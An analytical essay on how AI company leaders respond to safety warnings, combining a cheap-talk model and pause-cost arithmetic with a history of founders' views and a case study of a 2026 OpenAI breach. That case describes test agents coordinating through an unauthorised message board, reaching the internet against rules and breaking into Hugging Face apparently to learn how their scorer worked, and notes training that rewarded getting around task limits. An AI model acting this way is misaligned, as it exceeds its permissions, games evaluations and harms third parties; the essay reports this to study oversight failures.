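Some scientists want more caution than their leaders do, and everyone involved knows it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what an adviser can communicate to a decision-maker whose goals differ somewhat from the adviser's. The model helps explain why a sensible leader may not take a warning at face value.

Suppose a chief executive would delay a launch by between 0 and 20 weeks if she knew everything, and at first she thinks every length in that range is equally likely. Her safety scientist knows the right delay by her standards, but he always wants two weeks more. The model puts the possible delays on a scale from 0 to 1, so his two-week bias, *b*, is 0.1. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one they want.

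If the leader believed any figure the scientist gave, the scientist would add two weeks to it. If the leader then subtracted two weeks, the scientist would add four, so she cannot rely on his exact figures. But he can still tell her credibly whether the danger is low or high. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare shows where the line between "low" and "high" must fall.

Let *t* be the dividing line. When she hears "low", she knows only that the right delay is between 0 and *t*, so she chooses the midpoint, *t*/2. When she hears "high", she chooses (1 + *t*)/2. For him to have no reason to mislead her, he must be indifferent between the two messages when the right delay is exactly *t*. The delay he wants is then *t* + *b*, and it has to lie halfway between her two responses:

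*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2],

which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3, or six weeks. She delays for three weeks if he says "low" and for 13 if he says "high". He could not make a third message credible, because *k* messages are credible only if the bias *b* is below 1/[2*k*(*k* − 1)], which is about 0.083 for three messages. When the bias reaches 0.25, or five weeks, the dividing line falls to zero, so he can convey nothing and she delays for ten weeks whatever he says.

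"High" is a less precise message than "low" because it covers a much wider range, from six weeks to 20. A danger that warrants a 19-week delay gets the same 13 weeks as one that warrants seven. A leader therefore learns more when a cautious scientist says that a model is fairly safe than when the same scientist raises the alarm.

Discounting an adviser is still very different from ignoring him. If the chief executive heard nothing, her average squared error would be 1/12. With the two messages it is (0.3<sup>3</sup> + 0.7<sup>3</sup>)/12, which is 63 per cent lower. Bias in this model means only that the scientist and the chief executive want different things, so it doesn't show that he is wrong to want more caution. If she gives too little weight to harm suffered by people outside the company, his extra two weeks may be closer to what the public would choose, but she will still discount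 his advice just as much. She should also discount the advice of a sales director who always wants to launch early.

The model applies only when the leader cannot check a claim and the scientist sacrifices nothing by making it. A scientist who can show the leader the test records does not depend on her trust, at least if she has time to read them. Actions that require a sacrifice are also more credible than words. For example, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before receiving his shares, he gave people a reason to think he was sincere, though he could still have been mistaken.

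### When a pause is worth its cost

A leader who believes a warning still has to decide whether it justifies a pause. Let *h* be the chance of harm if the company goes ahead, *a* the share of that harm that a pause would avert, *L* the loss if the harm happens, and *C* the cost of the delay. The pause is worth making if

*haL* > *C*.

Suppose that the delay would cost $200 million, that the harm would cost $20 billion, and that a pause would avert half of it. The company should then pause if the chance of harm is above 2 per cent, because 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion is $200 million. With the cost of delay unchanged, the threshold varies a great deal with the other two figures:

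| Possible loss | Pause averts half the harm | Pause averts a twentieth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 20% | Never worth it |
| $20 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $200 billion | 0.2% | 2% |

A leader may be right to refuse a pause even if the scientist who wants it is right about the danger. The scientist may have no idea what the company would do with an extra month, and a pause that ends with the same model, the same tests and the same doubts averts very little harm. A pause also averts little if a rival would soon cause the same harm anyway. A scientist has a better case for a pause if she can explain what people would do during it.

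The table also shows why a leader's record can be misleading. Suppose a company with a 2 per cent threshold receives 100 warnings, each with a 5 per cent chance of being right. If it pauses every time, it spends $20 billion on delays and averts $50 billion of expected harm. In about 95 of the 100 cases nothing would have happened anyway, so most of the pauses will look needless afterwards, even though the policy was good. A leader who overruled all 100 warnings would seem to have been right about 95 times, but would be responsible for about five disasters.

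The rule supports overruling some warnings too. If each warning had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, 100 pauses would still cost $20 billion but would avert only $10 billion of expected harm. But the leader may need to investigate before deciding. Suppose a $5 million investigation has a 1 in 10 chance of raising the estimate from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, and otherwise shows that there is no danger. At 10 per cent, a pause is worth $800 million more than it costs. The investigation is therefore worth $80 million on average, 16 times its price, even though the original warning was too weak to justify a pause. An executive who is right not to pause because a warning is probably wrong may still be making a mistake by not investigating it.

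When the possible loss is human extinction, the threshold falls so low that almost any warning seems to justify a pause. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay discussed the similarity of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. One of them asked whether it would delay any powerful technology until somebody proved it completely safe, by which time a less careful group would have built it. This is a real problem, because nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, and the rule could give opposite answers for the two. But it does not justify a leader in overruling staff who put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent.

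### Remembered warnings and the true hit rate

An executive who says most warnings are wrong is claiming that most would not have come true even if nobody had acted on them. People usually judge this from the warnings they remember, which are a biased sample. After a disaster, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it, as they did after Challenger, but nobody searches the files of a project that went well. Outsiders may therefore remember the GPT-4o update of 2025, which OpenAI released despite some testers' doubts and then withdrew, while executives remember GPT-2.

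A hypothetical company shows how much impressions of leaders' decisions can differ. Over several years, its leaders receive 200 serious warnings, ten of which are right. They act on 48, including eight of the ten, and prevent the harm. They overrule the other 152, of which 150 are wrong and two are followed by the accidents they warned about.

- An outsider who studies the accidents finds a warning before each one, and concludes that the company's scientists are always right.
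- A chief executive who looks back at the warnings she overruled finds that two of 152 came true, or 1.3 per cent.
- The true hit rate is ten in 200, or 5 per cent.

If the threshold for a pause is 2 per cent, the chief executive would never pause if she relied on her own figure, whereas the true figure would justify pausing for a typical warning. Her figure shows that she has been good at picking which warnings to overrule, but she would be wrong to apply it to a new warning that nobody has examined yet. It leaves out the eight disasters she prevented by pausing, and she may even remember those pauses as false alarms.

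To find out how often warnings are right, a company would have to record every serious warning before anyone knows the outcome. The scientist would state what might happen, by when, how likely it is, and what the company should do about it. The leaders would record their decision and reasons. People who had no part in that decision would later check whether the danger had been real. They would also have to check warnings the company acted on, perhaps by testing the model without the fix in a secure setting. The company should also record harm that nobody predicted, since a team that gives few false alarms may be missing most of the dangers.

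Even a careful record takes a long time to become useful. If 5 per cent of warnings are right, there is about a 21 per cent chance that none of the first 30 will be. Leaders could also misuse the results. With a threshold of 2 per cent, they should want to hear about dangers that have only a 1 in 50 chance of being real, so most of a good adviser's warnings will be false alarms. If leaders punish false alarms, scientists will report only what they are nearly sure of. A larger share of warnings will then be right, but the company will be less safe. It would be fairer to compare results with the odds each scientist gave. A scientist who gives 20 warnings at 5 per cent each and is right about one has judged the risk well.

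Scientists can't have a track record of predicting a catastrophe that could happen only once. Leaders could still check how well dissenting scientists have judged smaller dangers and near misses, though someone good at predicting software faults may not be good at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

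## Did founders and executives know of the danger?

If leaders go ahead because they do not see what matters, we would not expect them to have described the danger beforehand. The founders of the main AI companies wrote a good deal, and a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman has made many of their private emails public. Some of the emails date from before the companies had anything to sell.

### Before and at the founding

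Shane Legg was thinking about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), he studied how the best possible intelligent machine would behave and ended by discussing what such machines would mean for the world. In 2011, as TIME later reported, he told the website LessWrong that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. In the same interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. According to TIME, he used to raise the risks with job candidates to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers".

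In the earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new laboratory. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

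Altman was asking a rich man who feared AI to back his project, so talking about danger helped his case. The planned bylaw is better evidence of what he believed, because it would have restricted Altman too. The public announcement that December was milder, but OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".

In their emails, the founders wrote more about the danger that the wrong people would control AI than about the danger that nobody would. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a victory for DeepMind would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In August 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not negotiate on one point, that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. A founder could hold all these views without having thought much about an AI that nobody controls.

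Anthropic's leaders made their clearest statements about the danger after founding the company. But its leading researchers had worked on the GPT models at OpenAI, so they knew what OpenAI had promised in its Charter.

### A promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

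This was an unusual promise for a company, though OpenAI would itself judge how close a rival was and whether it was careful enough. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that the promise was also least likely to take effect in the most dangerous races. A company has more reason to cut its precautions if it thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster, but then it is unlikely to call that rival "value-aligned". A company that hardly minds losing would readily step aside, but it has little reason to cut its precautions in the first place.

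OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) had already reported that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit. These changes suggest that OpenAI's leaders had become less willing to accept constraints, even though Altman was still describing the danger.

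### One sentence on extinction

On May 30, 2023, many of the field's leaders signed a one-sentence statement, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google "but notably not Meta", according to *Statement on AI Extinction*. The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) also named Sutskever as a signer. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers.

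After the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, nobody could say they had never heard of the danger. But the statement's single sentence leaves out how AI might cause extinction. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it, and so could someone who feared a superintelligence with goals of its own. The Center for AI Safety kept the statement short on purpose, and explained that it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

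Meta's leaders also knew the argument. According to the email archive, a New York Times reporter told Musk's office in 2016 that Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought AI much less likely to cause disaster than disease or violence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, considers a catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Both men had considered the danger and rejected it, which is the fact hardest to reconcile with the first explanation.

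### A number, and no plan

Axios reports that Amodei has since put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, and Musk has put it at around 20 per cent. It warns that some people who give such figures mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave a more specific estimate, a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Axios reported that in the same post of September 2026, he wrote that the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence", and was not clearly on track to have one. He was talking about future systems and, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'*, considered the risk from existing models "low".

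Hubinger's figure covers the whole industry and allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. If only a superintelligence could kill everyone, and there is an even chance of one within the decade, his estimate implies a risk of more than 20 per cent once one is built. Other researchers share his concern. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI.

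Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or "fear marketing". Fear of a powerful product may help to sell it, but it is harder to see what a company would gain from an employee admitting that it does not know how to make a later version safe. The remark is also good evidence that Anthropic's leaders have not overlooked alignment, since Hubinger runs the company's alignment work and was describing a problem it knows about and has not solved.

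A leader can know that AI might kill everyone and still not see what this means for the company's own plan. The founders' decisions to share their research and start new companies show how thoroughly they had considered those implications.

### Openness

In its founding announcement, OpenAI "strongly encouraged" its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. In a March 2016 email about a Wired fact checker's questions, Brockman gave one argument for spreading AI widely. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

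Hassabis had already objected to open-sourcing AI in an email to Musk on January 2, 2016, three weeks after the announcement. He wrote that it was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the message, with his name, from a court document. Hassabis linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

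Sutskever restated the essay's argument fairly. If AI goes through a hard takeoff of rapid self-improvement, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

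OpenAI's leaders had therefore recognized this consideration but postponed acting on it. As early as June 2015, Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source. Brockman proposed telling Wired that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI wrote in its public Charter that it expected to publish less, and it began withholding work in 2019 with GPT-2.

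The delay was still a choice. Sutskever told his colleagues that openness would help them hire, whereas OpenAI's public announcement had given a different reason, that it wanted to build value for everyone. He did not say how close AI would have to be before they became less open. OpenAI (2024) published his email to show that Musk had never understood the mission to mean open-sourcing AGI. The company had an obvious interest in choosing that email, but the version in the court document has the same wording.

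Sutskever's reply also leaves a gap in Brockman's argument. If ten groups each build a powerful AI, and each system independently has a 90 per cent chance of having good goals, the chance that all ten do is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. Spreading AI widely is then safe only if the good systems can restrain the bad ones. They might if all the systems are about equally capable, but Hassabis and Sutskever worried about one system pulling far ahead. Sutskever recognised that this would be a reason for secrecy later on, but he did not consider in his email whether research published in 2016 would help careless builders reach that point sooner.

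### A safer rival

In his first email to Musk, Altman assumed that somebody would build AI whatever he did, so what mattered was who built it first. He did not ask whether a new laboratory would make Google hurry. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, when DeepMind sold itself because it was short of money, according to a review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

OpenAI's launch immediately started a competition for staff. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. By February Musk was writing that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

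In the released emails from those first two years, the founders discuss at length how to compete with Google, but not whether their competing would make the race faster. Brockman did hope to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to shift the conversation towards humanity winning, not any one company. This omission proves little, because the two sides in a lawsuit chose which emails to release, some passages are blacked out, and the founders often spoke in person. But the founders could have known of this risk, since Legg had said in his 2011 interview that large companies or governments might "secretly panic" about AI and start an arms race. The founders of OpenAI probably missed the effect of their own entry, or did not think it important enough to write down.

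By 2018 OpenAI's leaders had seen the danger of a race, but they postponed dealing with it. The Charter's promise to step aside for a rival applied only once that rival was close to success. It didn't cover the years before that, when OpenAI intended to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because it believed advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI dropped the promise before any rival had triggered it.

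Anthropic's founders could hardly have missed the danger of a race, since the company they left to start a competitor had warned of one. They most likely saw the argument against adding a competitor and rejected it. Coxon said that people at Anthropic race because they expect no rival to be as responsible, but he was describing the company in 2026, so this is weak evidence of what its founders thought when they started it. If the founders did reason this way, their argument was serious, but it depended on their own judgement of how careful they would be under pressure.

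### What remains of the claim

These founders knew of the need for Friendly AI, contrary to the claim that leaders overlook it, and some of them even used the old name. In a call with Musk in September 2017, Sutskever suggested that OpenAI's mission could be to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI", according to notes published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Legg accepted the need but disagreed that the problem had to be solved first. When an interviewer asked him whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because nobody could make a system safe without understanding how it would work.

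But leaders can name the danger and still fail to plan for what is needed to address it. *OpenAI Email Archives* also includes a list that Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman two months before that call, setting out what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". The company had to have the best AI results each year, expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, grow from 55 people to 200 by 2020, and secure better hardware than its rivals. Nothing on the list would have made AGI's goals more likely to be good.

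The email was a progress report to a donor, so it is not a complete account of OpenAI's plans. It mentioned one safety problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system. Sutskever expected to "completely solve" the problem by the end of August, about seven weeks after the email, but researchers were still working on it years later.

In the simple formula for expected value, *p* is the chance of good goals. Sutskever knew that *p* was less than 1, but his list would have raised only the stakes. Telling him that AGI might be dangerous would have told him nothing new. He might have learned more if someone had asked him which item on the list would make AGI safe, or how close AGI would have to be before OpenAI stopped sharing its research.

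## Did warnings reach people who could act? The OpenAI breach of July 2026

A founder can know for years that AI may be dangerous and still not hear that a current test has gone wrong. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been working separately began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some OpenAI staff had first seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in, and two employees had warned executives about the company's testing.

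### Where the evidence comes from

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is the fullest record and includes a dated timeline. The figures for the agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

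METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry or the earlier incidents in training, and did not check OpenAI's technical report. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't confirm who at OpenAI knew about it.

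The employees' warning became public a month later in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report of September 29 that Business Standard republished. The Times had seen messages between the employees and executives. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

### Who knew what, and when

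The last column of this timeline sorts the missed moments by whether people failed to recognise the danger, recognised something but did not report it to someone more senior, or reported it and were refused.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees told top executives that tests of the newest models lacked proper monitoring | Executives answered that tests had to move as fast as possible to keep to the release schedule | Passed up and refused |
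| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Nobody told the leaders who handled the July incident, or they did not grasp it | Not passed up, as far as anyone has shown |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | Not recognised as dangerous, and apparently not passed up |
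| July 5–7 | After a crash, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of an internal service | They repaired the service, and the tests resumed | Not recognised |
| July 11–13 | Nobody noticed the break-in at Hugging Face | The tests continued | Not recognised |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | None, but the break-in was a week old |

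The middle rows rest almost entirely on OpenAI's own account, and two of them are open to dispute.

### The emails to executives

The emails reached people who could act. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, cites employees who say that many day-to-day security decisions fell to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Their account does not establish who answered the emails.

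The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because OpenAI's executives did reply. But they reportedly talked about the schedule and did not dispute that monitoring was poor, and nobody has reported that they looked into it. On the published evidence, they seem to have acted like Plover's head of research, who filed the scientist's letter without examining it, though this reading could change if a longer exchange came to light.

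OpenAI later confirmed a gap like the one the employees had described. The company has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That estimate probably overstates how well any monitor the executives might have approved at the time would have worked. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, which nobody could have done beforehand. An alert also helps only if somebody stops the test, and on June 27 the test continued after an alert arrived.

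According to 杨, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for such reports. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve its security work faster. Neither statement explains why the two employees received the answer they did.

### The team that saw it in May

OpenAI describes the late-May sighting in one sentence, without saying which team it was, what the team thought was happening, or whether the team told anyone.

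Two commentaries on the breach go further than the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that the team decided not to interfere, halt work or report the matter up the chain, but the team may not have realised that there was anything to decide. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company "knew in late May", but it is unclear whether anyone outside one team knew what that team had seen. Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI published none of its employees' reasoning is better supported.

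OpenAI's denial also covers only some of its leaders. It states that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July, and those leaders may not include the people who ran the research. If the team told a senior researcher about the board in May, and that researcher told them to carry on, then the sighting was, like the emails, a warning that one person reported up the chain and another rejected.

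May was probably also the best time to act, because the model behind most of the breach learned some of its habits in training during these weeks. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their tasks, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as one training run went on. Intervening then might have changed what the model learned. By late June, stopping a test would have stopped the agents temporarily but not changed their habits.

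### The alert of June 27

The warning system partly worked on June 27. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that on-call staff "determined" that the test could continue. OpenAI says they "advised" this, so it is unclear whether someone more senior made the decision.

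The advice may have seemed reasonable, because a test of hacking is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. Suppose that agents get out of control in ten of 1,000 such tests, and that the tool raises an alert in all ten and in 190 harmless tests. Only 5 per cent of the alerts are serious. Responders who had dealt with many harmless alerts might well consider a new one explained once they knew which test had caused it.

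But a 5 per cent chance can be enough to justify a pause. By the rule in the discussion of dissent, if a pause would avert half the harm, it is justified whenever the possible harm is more than 40 times the loss from the interruption. Interrupting a test also loses much less than interrupting a product launch. Besides the alert, these responders had found agents communicating in a way nobody had authorised.

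Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the message board existed. If both statements are accurate, the responders had found the board but their leaders had not grasped this. This resembles the night before the Challenger launch, when NASA's senior officials did not hear of the engineers' objections because managers below them considered the matter settled.

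### Two days of repairs

OpenAI responded quickly on July 5, and as ordinary security work the response was mostly sensible. It took the damaged service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and told the company that makes the software. The tests resumed on July 7. By the early hours of July 8, agents were back on the internet through a route the repairs had not closed.

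The responders had acted on the warning, but they seem to have treated it only as evidence about the software, when it was also evidence about the agents. Plover's chief executive similarly mistook a letter about what her tests meant for a complaint about how many there were. The repairs at OpenAI erased the message board as a side effect, before the leaders understood what it was. The agents set up another within about a day of the restart.

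This makes it harder to say that an earlier stop would have prevented the breach. OpenAI did stop for about two days, and it did not help. If the responders had stopped the test on June 27 and made the same repairs, the agents might still have got out again. By the rule for pauses, a stop that prevents only a twentieth of the harm is worth making only if the harm is more than 400 times the loss from stopping. The responders needed both the pause and someone who knew what the team in May had seen.

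OpenAI did not learn of the break-in for a week. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether any OpenAI data was affected. Investigators linked the agents to the break-in on July 20, when they found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

### OpenAI's explanation

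In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter post published the same day, it says they "should have", which admits that OpenAI fell short and not only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach.

Some of the people involved can fairly argue that the danger was clear only in hindsight. Nobody had dealt with anything like this before, and a responder on July 5 had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack on another company. That argument is weaker for the executives, because the two employees did not need hindsight to see that the monitoring was inadequate. The technical report's timeline starts with the agents' first traces in April and leaves out the emails.

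OpenAI also says its teams were slow to understand because agents can misbehave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising them may take several kinds of specialist. A security engineer might see a software fault, while an alignment researcher might see an agent cheating on its task, which OpenAI describes as a long-standing problem in all the leading models. Each would recognise part of the problem as something familiar and could think it was somebody else's responsibility.

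OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the test would measure the models' full ability. This was not necessarily a sign of haste, since the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to release, ran similar tests without such safeguards (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026). The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because OpenAI could have watched the models' reasoning without making them less capable.

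### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI's new rules will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Monitors will cover all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, the responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Eventually, OpenAI wants serious problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

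The rules seem well suited to the failures between May and July. The team in late May would have had to report what it saw, and someone with the authority to approve the July 7 restart would have had to do so. On June 27 the responders would probably have had to pause the test, since the alert was not false. But although the rules put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, they still depend on what those people accept as proof, and the responders might have called the alert false because a hacking test is expected to involve hacking.

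OpenAI's plan covers misbehaviour that employees notice in a model, but in the emails the two employees objected to how their superiors ran the tests. None of the new rules would require an executive to investigate such an objection, or to answer it with a better reason than the release date.

### Rival readings

Lemieux and Abouzeid, of Georgetown University, compare the breach with theories from criminology and safety science. They find that it fits well with what the disaster researcher Turner called an incubation period, in which warnings build up but nobody recognises them. By their count, this period lasted about seven weeks at OpenAI, from the agents' first message on May 12 to the crash on July 4. They trace the main failure to late May, when nobody escalated what the team had seen.

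The paper claims only that OpenAI's failure to escalate fits the pattern the theory describes. It does not claim that the theory explains the failure at least as well as its rivals do, or that the evidence rules those rivals out. Its cases also all come from incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how often a company misses similar signs and nothing happens.

They treat Vaughan's normalization of deviance as only a hypothesis, because "one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance". This episode arguably contains several acceptances, in May, on June 27 and on July 7, but people can only get used to a danger sign they already know about. NASA's engineers knew about the burnt seals from earlier flights and judged each new one against them, while the people who restarted OpenAI's tests in July do not seem to have known what the team had seen in May. Vaughan's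 other idea, structural secrecy, fits these weeks better, because the knowledge existed in the company and did not reach the people who needed it.

Something similar happened at Hugging Face, the victim. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that its security system had pieced together signs of the attack but did not rate them as serious enough to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face was not testing these agents and had no release that depended on them, so a warning can evidently fail to reach people who could act even without that kind of pressure.

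A longer history of warnings might still support normalization. Five people told reporters that OpenAI's staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). This suggests that leaders lived with weak security for years, but the warnings were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets, so they do not show that anyone had grown used to misbehaving agents. Leaders who had grown used to the risk would also have behaved much like leaders who knowingly accepted it.

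Some staff favoured the second interpretation. AsiaOne reports that they left these conversations believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, answered that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". In August, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, so the company evidently already had the staff for it but had assigned them to other work.

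The executives' reply to the two employees is the best evidence for production pressure, but it does not prove that the pressure came from rivals. Customers or a planned sale of shares can also make a release date matter. The pressure is also only loosely linked to the breach. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so testing it did not obviously delay a launch. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, played a smaller part.

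The view that leaders do not see what matters explains the response of July 5 fairly well, but it does not explain the refusal. The warning "Nobody is monitoring these tests properly" was easy to understand. If the executives understood it and went on anyway, the case counts against Wei Dai's assumption that leaders hold back when they can see a problem. They could still have been right to overrule the employees if they examined the warning and found good reasons to think the tests were safe. So far OpenAI has not given any such reasons.

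The evidence therefore best supports structural secrecy as the explanation for what happened from May to July, and production pressure as the explanation for the emails. The second conclusion depends on whether the Times reported the exchange fairly.

### Documents that would decide

A few internal records could settle most of what remains in dispute:

- **The full exchange of emails, with dates.** A reply that discussed the risk, or a record that somebody investigated it, would suggest that executives overruled the warning after weighing it. If the only answer was about the schedule, they refused to consider it.
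- **The May team's messages.** These would show whether the team thought the behaviour was dangerous and whom it told. An instruction from above to carry on would turn a failure to report into a refusal.
- **The incident log for June 27.** If the responders cited earlier, similar activity as a reason not to worry, that would be real evidence of normalization. If they knew of none, it would point to structural secrecy.
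- **The approval to restart on July 7.** This would show who made the decision, what they knew about the agents, and whether a deadline came up.
- **A few years of alerts from tests, with the outcome of each.** If staff gradually let more serious activity pass, the company was drifting. The same records would show how many alerts were harmless, and so whether the advice of June 27 was a reasonable bet.

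Some of these records may still become public. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the breach, and that attorneys general in other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

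## What leaders did when they were warned

The two employees' complaints about unmonitored tests reached OpenAI's top executives, and several other warnings since 2020 also reached people who could act on them. Structural secrecy, which keeps warnings from reaching leaders, therefore explains little in these cases. The leaders may have misunderstood the warnings, grown used to the danger, feared a delay more, or had good reasons to disagree.

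### Google and the paper on language models

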